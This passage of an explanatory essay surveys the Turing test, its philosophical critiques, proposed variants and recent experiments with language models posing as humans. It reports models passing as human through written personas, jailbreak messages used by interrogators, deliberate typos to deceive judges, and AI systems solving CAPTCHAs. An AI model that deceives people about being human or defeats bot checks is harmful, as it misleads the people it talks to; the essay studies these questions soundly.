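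The main response, usually called the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, and so contain the whole system, but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program would then be a second system within the same head.

Searle grants that the room converses perfectly, so this dispute is more about understanding than behaviour. If intelligence requires understanding in his sense, no amount of conversation can establish it. Turing considered a similar doubt, that we can only know whether something thinks by being that thing. He replied that the same standard would prevent us from attributing thought to other people, which few of us are willing to accept. This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but it is less effective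 against someone who points out that other people have brains like ours. That similarity gives us a reason to attribute thought to them that we don't have for a machine.

### Questions only a human could answer

Turing conceded that an intelligent machine might fail his test. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argues that this problem is much bigger than Turing realised. He accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thinks the test can detect only human intelligence from a particular culture.

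French imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can never distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. The test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, bats and hummingbirds.

The questions that would expose a machine are those French calls *subcognitive*, whose answers depend on unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such effects in a group of people before the test, give both witnesses the same task, and identify the human as the witness whose results are closer to the group's average.

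If this seems unfair, the interrogator can ask for ratings from 0 to 10, such as how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal. French thinks it is awful, because it brings to mind "ugly", "thug", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suits a child's teddy bear, since it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", but it would not suit a glamorous film star. Other questions use only everyday words, such as how good purses are as weapons or dry leaves are as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who has played in a pile of them sees the connection. French argues that we cannot ban such questions, because we cannot separate them from ordinary ones. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he claims that no computer could pass a rigorous test without having experienced the world as humans do.

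The strongest reply is that people write down much of what they experience. A simple program that draws statistics from a search engine covering about 350 million web pages can give appropriate answers to a sample of French's questions, even though it has never had a body or a childhood. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies for catching a language model, and they suggest that the models' training text contains plenty of material on the subject. However, interrogators who typed nonsense or said something strange were among the most accurate. None of the interrogators compared answers with a survey, as French proposed, so these results don't show whether his procedure would work.

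French's procedure is also flawed because the interrogator picks the witness who is closer to the average, and individual people differ from the average. If they typically differ from the average rating by two points, a machine that can estimate it to within one point will usually come closer than the human, and the interrogator will choose the machine. A better interrogator would also check whether the answers vary as much as one person's normally do.

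French's claim that a machine must live a human life to pass the Turing test now looks too strong, because it underestimates what a machine can learn from text. But his argument that passing isn't necessary for intelligence doesn't depend on that claim. An intelligent being from another culture or planet could fail by judging a cereal name differently from the humans it is compared with.

### A poor goal for a science

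Hayes and Ford accept that Turing's idea helped start artificial intelligence as a field, but argue that researchers should stop treating his idea as their goal.

Hayes and Ford's main complaint is that the game rewards deception. A machine that calculates instantly or never misspells a word has to hide it. The winner of one Loebner competition sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. In the three-party game, the machine must also persuade the interrogator that the real human is the machine, so it has to keep track of the impression it is making. Hayes and Ford conclude that the test calls for "not an artificial intelligence, but an artificial con artist". Work on the disguise does not make the machine better at anything else.

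Hayes and Ford also think that the goal of passing the Turing test leads researchers to dismiss their own successes. People criticised expert systems, which applied specialist knowledge to narrow problems, because they worked only in their intended domain, a complaint nobody would make about most machines. A machine with the abilities of a dog would be a real achievement, but it would never win an imitation game. Hayes and Ford compare the field to early aviation. Inventors who didn't know how birds flew had good reason to copy feathers, beaks and flapping wings, but progress came quickly once they stopped imitating birds.

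Another of their objections, that the test detects only complete success and so cannot measure progress, is overstated, because win rates vary by degree and researchers can use them to compare systems. The aviation analogy also assumes that the goal is to build something useful or to understand intelligence in general. But simulating a population or replacing a person in a conversation does require imitating people, the equivalent of building a mechanical bird.

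Hayes and Ford's criticism of the test as a goal also affects its value as evidence. *The flawed Turing test* describes a hypothetical AI that is built to track rats across a city and unexpectedly passes a Turing test. This would be impressive because nobody had designed the system to pass, and more impressive than a pass by a system designed solely for that purpose.

How strongly a pass supports intelligence depends on how much more likely an intelligent machine is to pass than an unintelligent one. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligent machine would pass 90% of the time. If an unintelligent rat-tracker would pass once in 1,000 tests, a pass favours intelligence by 900 to 1. If developers can train an unintelligent machine to pass half of the time, a pass favours intelligence by less than 2 to 1. Nobody knows the real figures, but training machines to pass should shrink this ratio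 only if it helps unintelligent machines more than intelligent ones, which is likely when tricks are easier to learn than thinking.

### Three different properties

Most of these disputes involve three properties that the phrase "passing the Turing test" conflates, though each can occur without the others: being intelligent, behaving as humans do, and being taken for human.

| Case | Intelligent? | Behaves as humans do? | Taken for human? |
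|---|---|---|---|
| Block's table, during its hour | No, according to Block | Yes | Yes |
| A dog | Yes, to some degree | No | No |
| ELIZA, with an interrogator who picks it | No | No | Yes |
| A woman in a Loebner contest whose long, well-written answers made some judges rate her as a machine | Yes | Yes | No |

The last case, from Hayes and Ford, shows that judges can be wrong about people as well as machines. Judges' criteria also change over time. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test is better understood as a test of human-likeness than of intelligence. In 1950, intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to seeming human, and Turing expected interrogators to ask about chess and poetry. Some interrogators now judge a witness to be human because it doesn't know something.

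A win rate measures only how often interrogators judged the machine to be human. We can't conclude from it that the machine behaves as humans do unless we also have reason to think that the interrogators would have noticed if it didn't. To conclude that the machine is intelligent, we need reason to think that nothing unintelligent could have produced the same behaviour.

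## Variants of the test and what each one changes

Researchers have proposed many variants of the Turing test to make a pass harder to fake or easier to interpret. Most change one main part of the test: the number of witnesses, the channel, the task, the judge, or the standard the replies must meet. The change usually fixes one fault but not the others, and sometimes adds a new one.

### One witness or two

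In 1952 Turing described a version with only one witness, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test*. A jury questions the witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) calls this two-party version "viva voce" and the three-party game "parallel-paired". The two-party version needs fewer people, so it is easier to run.

The weakness of the two-party test is that its result depends on how suspicious the judge is. Suppose a judge scores each witness on how human it seems. Real humans score one point higher on average than a certain machine, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The judge answers "human" when a score is above some cut-off. A trusting judge, whose cut-off is one point below the machine's average, calls the machine human 84% of the time, while a suspicious judge, whose cut-off is two points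 above it, does so 2% of the time. In a three-party game, each judge can pick the witness with the higher score, and the machine wins 24% of games with either judge.

A two-party experiment can partly correct for this by including human witnesses. The trusting judge calls 98% of them human and the suspicious judge 16%, so both have a distinguishing advantage of about 0.14. This understates how well they can tell humans from machines, because a cut-off halfway between the human and machine averages would raise their advantage to 0.38. A direct comparison doesn't have this problem. It also lets one interrogator put the same questions to both witnesses, so it supports a stronger conclusion.

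Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), expected the three-party game to be harder for machines, and early results fit this. GPT-4 passed for human in about half of its two-party conversations, but interrogators in *A Rigorous Turing Test* identified a related model, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 three-party games. The format may not be the only reason, since those three-party games had no time limit and lasted about 14 minutes on average, and the model's instructions required formal language, which may have made it easier to identify. GPT-4.5's later win rate of 73% shows that a machine can also succeed when interrogators compare it directly with a human.

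*A Rigorous Turing Test* also ran Turing's man-and-woman game as a benchmark. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not significantly different from chance. For these participants, Turing's own comparison therefore set nearly the same threshold as the modern 50% mark.

A three-party result still depends on the human witness, since a dull or careless one makes the machine look better. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a group version in which 17 people and 19 language models held discussions and everyone was both judge and witness. This compares the models with many humans instead of one, but people who also judge, unlike those who are only witnesses, have something to gain by misleading the others and may pretend to be chatbots, as some players of *Human or Not?* did.

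### Adding a body

Turing used text so that appearance wouldn't affect the verdict, but a text-only test also leaves out most of what people can do. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, therefore proposed the Total Turing Test. In this test, a robot that doesn't have to look human must do everything real people can do in the world, in a way that a person can't distinguish from how people do it.

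Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, argues that a partial imitation reveals little about how a mind works. He calls such imitations "toys", because there are always more ways to produce a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess, than to produce all of it. He also argues that words must connect somewhere to the things they describe, since someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would only get from one unknown word to another. He found it hard to imagine a machine that could talk coherently about objects forever without having encountered any.

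Language models trained on text now talk about objects well enough to pass tests of 5 and 15 minutes. This weakens the second argument but doesn't refute it, because Harnad had in mind a test that could last a lifetime. He also points out that a pen-pal could enclose a blue object with a letter and ask for a comment on it, which a machine limited to text could not give.

Harnad thinks the Chinese room argument does not apply to the Total Turing Test. The person in the room can carry out every step of a program but cannot take the place of a robot's cameras and limbs, so cannot claim to be the whole system. Harnad still accepts that no such test can guarantee that a robot has a mind.

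Adding a body can also make a test easier to pass. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, had 34 people ask a robot for information and decide whether to hand it a package. A hidden human chose the robot's replies for half of the participants, and the language model GPT-4o-mini chose them for the rest. Participants were right in 71 of 136 trials (52%), no better than chance. But they answered "AI" in 53 of the 68 trials with the model and in 50 of the 68 with a human operator. The model was hard to distinguish from the human operators because they usually seemed like machines too.

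The set-up probably caused this. The operators typed their replies, a synthetic voice read them out, and the robot made the same programmed movements for both kinds of operator. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a one-minute nonverbal test in which a judge interacts with a robot and decides whether someone is controlling it remotely. That test would have the same weakness if the robot could not reproduce its operator's reactions.

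*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) extends the Turing test to other animals. In its embodied Turing test, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and would pass if its behaviour were indistinguishable from a real beaver's. Each species has its own test, and researchers would work through worms, flies, fish and rodents towards primates, often in simulation. They would compare each artificial animal's behaviour with recordings of real animals. This tests physical skills that conversation leaves out, but a machine could match the recordings and still differ in behaviour that nobody recorded.

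### Art and expertise

Other variants replace open conversation with a more demanding task. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the original Lovelace test in 2001. A machine passes if it can reliably produce something its designers can't explain. The test is a poor guide to modern neural networks, because their designers often can't explain a particular output, even an unimpressive one.

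*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* asks whether people can recognise AI-generated art and whether they esteem it. The two can differ, since people may admire a picture they know a machine made, or mistake a bad one for human work. Only recognition bears on whether the machine is indistinguishable from a human artist.

In an expert-domain test, such as the one the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed in 2003, a specialist questions a machine and a human expert about their shared field. A specialist is hard to fool with vague answers. But Harnad's point about fragments applies here too, since a machine could master one field and have few other human abilities. A machine that knew more than the human expert would also have to hide its extra knowledge to seem human.

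### Answers that anyone can check

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that didn't rely on a judge's impressions at all, and in 2010 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes its history. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

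The machine gets one sentence from the pair, chosen at random, and must say what the pronoun refers to. Any clue outside the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so a machine that relies on such clues will be right only half the time. The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve by counting how often words such as "racecar" and "fast" appear together. People should get almost every answer right, and Levesque argued that the test would be trivial to mark and difficult to game.

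In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. The first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Language models trained on large amounts of text then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever tricks for one narrow kind of problem. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, concluded that he was right and that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense. Some researchers had suggested that machines should also explain their answers, but then somebody would have to judge the explanations, which is the kind of judgment the schemas were meant to avoid.

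*Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) defines a CAPTCHA as a test that a program can generate and grade, and that most humans can pass but current programs cannot. In one early design, the user had to type three of the seven distorted words in an image. Websites needed such tests because programs were posing as people. In a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, students at MIT and Carnegie Mellon wrote programs that gave each of their universities over 21,000 votes, while every other school got fewer than 1,000.

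Von Ahn and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs would be useful even if they failed, because anyone who wrote a program to beat one would have solved a problem in AI. This has largely happened with distorted text. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and four solved every text puzzle. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across all ten kinds.

The researchers also ran eight of the ten kinds with a check on how the model clicked and dragged to reach the answer. Claude Opus 4.6's average on these fell from 88% to 24%. Newer models may do better. This check also makes marking less straightforward, because the designers have to decide which ways of dragging a puzzle piece are legitimate.

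Winograd schemas and ordinary CAPTCHAs have right answers, so a gullible judge cannot spoil the result. Wrong answers can reveal that a machine lacks a skill, but a high score can't show that a human gave the answers, because it doesn't record how people hesitate, disagree, make characteristic mistakes and hold opinions on questions with no right answer. Suppose that people get 95% of Winograd schemas right and a machine gets them all right. The machine's perfect score would distinguish it from most people, because fewer than 1% of them would answer 100 schemas in a row without a mistake.

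### Machines as judges

In 1996 the cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed an *inverted* Turing test, in which the machine is the judge and has to judge as a person would. A program that marks a CAPTCHA, by contrast, only has to compare answers with a key. To pass Watt's test, the machine must identify the machines that human observers identify, but it must not be able to tell apart two humans, or a human and a machine that passes the ordinary test. A perfect detector would therefore not pass, because it would also identify machines that fool people.

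*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) explains that Watt wanted to measure people's natural tendency to recognise minds like their own. In the paper's experiment, 36% of GPT-4's verdicts on transcripts were correct, compared with 65% for the people who had held the conversations.

*The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) points out that the inverted test is also easy to cheat, because a program could work mechanically through a list of good test questions without being able to hold a conversation. To prevent this, the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposes the meta-Turing test, in which humans and machines question and judge one another. A machine must then both seem human and recognise humans. A simple list of questions is no longer enough to pass, but whether the machine is judged to seem human still depends on what the judges happen to notice.

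### Adding a quality threshold

*Dual Turing Test* (Messina, 2025) proposes a test in which the judge succeeds by catching the machine, and both witnesses must give replies of similar and adequate quality. The quality requirement would prevent a machine from passing with evasive or childish answers, and would prevent the judge from recognising it just because its answers were much better. Messina has not run the test.

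Each round starts with a new prompt. The human gives a reply u and the machine gives a reply m. A function Q assigns each reply a number for its quality, based on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and empathy. The replies must satisfy three conditions:

Q(u) ≥ τ, Q(m) ≥ τ, |Q(u) − Q(m)| ≤ δ

Here τ is the minimum quality and δ is the largest allowed difference in quality. The judge, f, sees the two replies in random order and says which one is the machine's. The prompts start with facts and calculation, move on to reasoning and wordplay, and end with introspection and empathy.

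After N rounds, the judge's accuracy is the share of rounds in which the judge was right. Messina's *minimax* formula gives the accuracy that the best judge can guarantee:

max_f min_(m₁, …, m_N) ∈ M (1/N) Σ 1{f is right in round i}

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the judge is right and 0 otherwise, so its sum over all rounds, divided by N, is the judge's accuracy. M is the set of all sequences of machine replies that meet the quality conditions. The "min" selects the replies in M that make the accuracy as low as possible, tailored to how that judge decides. The "max" selects the judge with the highest accuracy against such replies. The test succeeds if the result is at least α, and Messina suggests 0.70 as an example.

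No judge can guarantee 0.70 under these rules. The machine may copy the human's reply, because a copy has the same quality and so meets all three conditions. The judge then sees two identical replies in random order and will be right only half the time on average. Hiding the human's reply from the machine would not help, because a machine that gave each possible reply as often as the human does would also hold the judge to 0.50. The judge can guarantee more than that only if something prevents the machine from matching the human, such as a limit on its computing power, and the formula contains no such limit.

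The quality function may also exclude ordinary human behaviour. Messina suggests measuring a reply's fluency by the probability a large language model assigns to it. Rathi and colleagues note that text from such models tends to be more probable than text that people write. A strict threshold could therefore reject human replies for being improbable, and the judge would then compare the machine only with the people who write most like one.

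Messina also wants to use the test in training, by penalising replies that a detector rates as hard to recognise as machine-written. This would push the system towards being distinguishable from a human.

### Would a harder test settle the target?

| Variant | Task | Judge | What a pass would show | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party | Converse alone with the judge | A person | This judge accepts the machine as human | Depends on how suspicious the judge is |
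| Three-party | Converse alongside a human | A person | The machine seems at least as human as the witness | A poor human witness helps the machine |
| Total Turing Test | Do everything people do | Any normal person | Human abilities in words and actions | Cannot guarantee a mind |
| Embodied (animals) | Behave like a given species | Comparison with recordings | A match with the recorded behaviour | Misses unrecorded behaviour |
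| Lovelace (art) | Make art | Viewers | People can't pick out the machine's art | Admiration is not evidence of likeness |
| Expert-domain | Answer questions in one field | A specialist | Expert-level answers in that field | Narrow skill is enough |
| Winograd schemas | Interpret pronouns | An answer key | Correct interpretation | Solvable without general common sense |
| Inverted | Tell humans from machines | The machine | It judges much as people do | A fixed list of questions may be enough |
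| CAPTCHA | Solve a puzzle | A program | The skill that the puzzle needs | Machines acquire the skill |
| Dual | Match a human's quality | A person or program | The judge can catch any allowed machine | Copying the human limits the judge to 50% |

Making the test harder does not fully settle what "indistinguishable from a human" means. The Total Turing Test is the strongest candidate, because it covers every task and has no time limit. *Language Writ Large* (2024) adds that any normal human must be unable to distinguish the machine's performance from that of any normal human. But somebody still has to decide who counts as normal, whether judges may use instruments, and whether the machine should behave like one consistent person or vary as a population does. Similarly, the rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet require hours of interviews but don't specify how skilled the judges must be.

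A test can also be too hard to be informative. French compares the Turing test to certifying people as strong only if they can lift an enormous rock. If nobody can lift it, replacing it with a 25-tonne rock doesn't improve the test. He thinks the standard text test, applied rigorously, is already too hard to be useful, even without the Total Turing Test's requirement of a body. Recent results have weakened his claim that no machine could pass, but he is right that difficulty alone doesn't make a test informative.

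Harnad also thinks that a test can demand too much. He imagines someone discovering that nine friends of 40 years are artificial. Three work quite differently from humans inside, three work like humans inside but are made of synthetic materials, and three are biologically identical to humans. Harnad argues that none of them should lose their civil rights, so differences inside the body don't matter and a test of behaviour is enough.

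*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a test that requires a model's internal representations, as well as its behaviour, to be indistinguishable from those of humans or animals. If a model includes a mechanism for variation, the test could also require separate copies of it to differ from one another as real animals do. This would specify the target more fully than a judge's verdict does, because it covers variation between individuals. However, a model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference, so a poor imitation could pass if the recordings are noisy or the sample is small.

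## What recent tests with human judges found

A poor imitation can also pass an ordinary Turing test if the sample is small. The value of a pass therefore depends partly on the number of games, as well as on who the interrogators were and what they asked.

In 2023, more than 1.5 million players of *Human or Not?* chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, they guessed correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a machine. In the text-based tests of 2025 and 2026, interrogators often did no better than chance, but listeners in a test of spoken conversation did much better.

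### A thousand five-minute games

The most detailed evidence comes from Jones and Bergen. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at the same time, on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose which one was the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Participants got no feedback between rounds.

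The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes, enough for only about four questions. No message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not expose it.

The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and Llama played both with and without a persona prompt. The table gives each machine's win rates, including those from a later study with 15-minute games. A dash means the machine did not play under those conditions.

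| Machine witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

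With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half of its games in both groups, while Llama did so only with the Prolific workers. GPT-4.5 probably won so often because it fitted interrogators' idea of a human better than the real humans did.

### What the persona prompt added

Even the models without a persona were told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Their instructions also included the rules that human players saw, a description of the screen, news from after the model's training data ended, and, for the games with undergraduates, the current psychology courses.

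The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. Without the character, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

GPT-4.5 could evidently write like a convincing human, but people had to specify in the prompt what that human would sound like. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. This is a fair defence of the claim that a machine passed, but that machine was a model combined with a character people had written for it, and the model alone did much worse.

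The researchers also chose that character because its prompt had done best with human judges in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. GPT-4.5 and Llama were the best-performing models in that study. The 73% comes from new games played for the main experiment, so it is not just a lucky score from the exploratory round. But the experiment doesn't show which features of the prompt mattered or how well another character would do.

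### Why a pass is hard to prove

Most experimenters start by assuming that two things do not differ. They reject this assumption, called the null hypothesis, if it would make the data very surprising. In a Turing test, the null hypothesis is that interrogators do no better than chance, which is what a developer hopes to show. Failing to reject it may mean that the machine imitates humans well, or that there were too few games to show that it doesn't.

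Llama's games with the undergraduates illustrate the problem. With its persona prompt, Llama won 49 of 108 games, or 45%. This is not significantly below 50%, so it counts as a pass. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.08, but its own test statistic of −0.961 corresponds to about 0.17. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05.)

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true win rates that fit the data, runs from about 36% to 55%. If the true rate were 36%, interrogators would be right 64% of the time. Llama would have passed by the same test with only 46 wins. A machine with a true win rate of 40% would pass a test of this size about one time in three.

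To show that a machine is level with humans, researchers would need to demonstrate *equivalence*. They would decide in advance how large a difference from 50% they could ignore, then show that the true win rate lies within that margin. With a margin of five percentage points on either side, a machine whose true rate was exactly 50% would need about 860 games for an 80% chance of success, but no machine in the five-minute experiments played more than 254.

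Some odd results also count as passes under the weaker standard. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games with Prolific workers (42%), which was not significantly below chance either. Jones and Bergen sensibly do not treat this as a robust pass, since the same system clearly failed with the undergraduates.

ELIZA won only 18% of its games with the undergraduates, so not all interrogators were guessing, though some may have been. If all of ELIZA's wins came from interrogators who guessed, and guessers picked ELIZA half of the time, then about 37% of verdicts were guesses. Guessing pulls every machine's win rate towards 50%, so without it Llama's 45% would have been about 43%. Even this small correction is probably too large, because many people who picked ELIZA gave reasons for their choice.

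Including ELIZA also does not narrow the interval around Llama's result. GPT-4.5 with its persona had a win rate of 73% over 254 games, which neither random guessing nor too few games can explain.

### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, such as asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Many games fell into several of these categories.

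Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as one telling it to ignore everything it had read. These were not the most popular approaches. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful.

These comparisons don't prove that jailbreaks work. Few people used them, and those who did may have been better interrogators in general. Randomly assigning some interrogators to use a jailbreak would show whether jailbreaks help, but Jones and Bergen leave that experiment for a later study.

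Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing style (27% of games), such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Some said only that they could "just tell". Their verdicts were most accurate when they relied on how a witness handled questions or on gaps in its knowledge. One interrogator, for example, noticed that a witness always answered with another question.

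The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific workers, who asked more about emotions and tried more often to get witnesses to say something taboo. The undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of strategy was not the main reason they did better. Sharing a campus with the human witness may have helped them, since they could ask about local lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

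### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is little time to get to know somebody, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and made every game last the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Across the 396 games, the median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), only just significantly above chance. Llama won 84 of 151 (56%), with a confidence interval of about 48% to 63%. Llama's result is better evidence than the undergraduate games provided that interrogators could not reliably pick out the human. They correctly identified ELIZA as the machine 83% of the time.

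It is less clear whether the extra time helped them. Llama's win rate among Prolific workers was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the longer ones, a drop that could easily be due to chance. In the original experiment, interrogators were more accurate against Llama in longer games, but they could end those games whenever they liked, so the longer ones may have had more careful interrogators. When everyone had to use the full 15 minutes, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy.

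### A Finnish test

All of these games were in English, with American participants, and the models that passed used a character written by researchers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, changed both conditions. They expected a language model to do worse in Finnish, because there is much less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They preregistered a prediction that the model would fail.

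The researchers also asked the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to write its own persona prompt. The prompt described a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, is sometimes evasive, and avoids lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human's reply. This removed a clue that judges might have used and may have helped the model pass.

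In May 2026, 36 people completed the test online. Each person judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. A judge typed a question, saw both answers together, picked the one they thought came from the human and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation.

Seventeen final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarise this with an identification ratio:

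(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that judges were always right, and 0 means that they did no better than chance. The result was 0.03, so the model passed. But with only 36 games, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Judges who always decided and were right 68% of the time would score 0.36. The result is therefore only weak evidence that judges could not tell the model from a human at all, though it is good evidence that they were far from always right.

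The test had no crude machine like ELIZA to show whether the judges were paying attention. Their reasons partly make up for this. The researchers sorted all 178 question-by-question verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge had used, and some kinds did much worse than guessing:

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
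| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who guessed would score close to zero whatever reason they gave, so the score of −0.35 for language means judges noticed a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In 23 verdicts, they explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those verdicts were right.

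One judge asked both witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old self. The first said not to worry so much about what other people think. The second recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge ignored the advice and chose the first witness as the human because of a missing comma and the colloquial verb form "mee".

The categories are imprecise, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the verdicts and settled these by discussion. The small advantage for knowledge of language models falls just short of statistical significance. The finding that colloquial language fails as a clue is much firmer, and it fits Jones and Bergen's result that the same model was far more convincing when it played a character who used slang.

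In earlier imitation games between people, by contrast, language had consistently been the best way to catch an outsider, because someone who has not lived in a community usually gets its everyday speech slightly wrong. Judges who relied on language to spot a language model were using a rule that works well on humans.

### Speech gives machines away

Turing's game left out voices, but *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with the systems in a studio. Most conversations lasted between 20 and 60 seconds. The researchers mixed these with recordings of two people talking. In an online game, 397 participants listened to conversations in English or Chinese and decided whether the second speaker was human, making 2,968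 judgments in total.

No system came close to passing. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real English speakers and 70% for real Chinese speakers. Even against the most convincing system in each language, listeners had a distinguishing advantage of 0.56 in English and 0.47 in Chinese.

The researchers made the task easier for the machines. They discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, evened out the pauses and volume, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems could not interrupt as people do. The listeners also couldn't ask questions. An interrogator in a live call would probably catch the systems even more easily.

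The systems fell short more in how they spoke than in what they said. When people rated the recordings on 18 features, the systems came close to humans for logic, pronunciation and remembering what had been said. They did worse on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath. They were also too agreeable. For example, a system might call someone's plan to spend five days in Korea an "absolutely amazing" choice.

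The researchers also tested the voice separately from the conversation by having text-to-speech programs read out scripts, some of which they had adapted from real human conversations. Listeners judged these recordings to be human only 26% to 38% of the time, so a good script was not enough to make an artificial voice convincing. The recordings still did better than most of the conversational systems.

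### Captions, colours and eye movements

A conversation uses many abilities at once, so a verdict on it doesn't show which of them a machine can imitate. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested some of these abilities separately in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), which covers six tasks. The three language tasks are captioning an image, responding to a word with an associated word, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks are naming the main colour of a scene, listing three objects in it, and predicting where a person would look.

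The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems. They ran 72,191 tests, in which 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided whether responses came from a human or a machine. Most judges saw a single response or a finished conversation and could not ask questions, which is why the researchers call the tests "Turing-like".

Human judges correctly identified machine-written captions only 46% of the time, and the machines' side of a conversation 47% of the time. These figures alone are not enough to calculate the judges' distinguishing advantage, which also depends on how often they mistook human responses for a machine's.

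A system can answer correctly without answering as a person would. For example, people asked to name three objects in a picture leave out most of what is there, and a machine that names different objects may be just as accurate but less human. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a system imitated people and how it scored on conventional performance measures. Li and colleagues found the same for speech and reasoning ability, but they compared only four systems.

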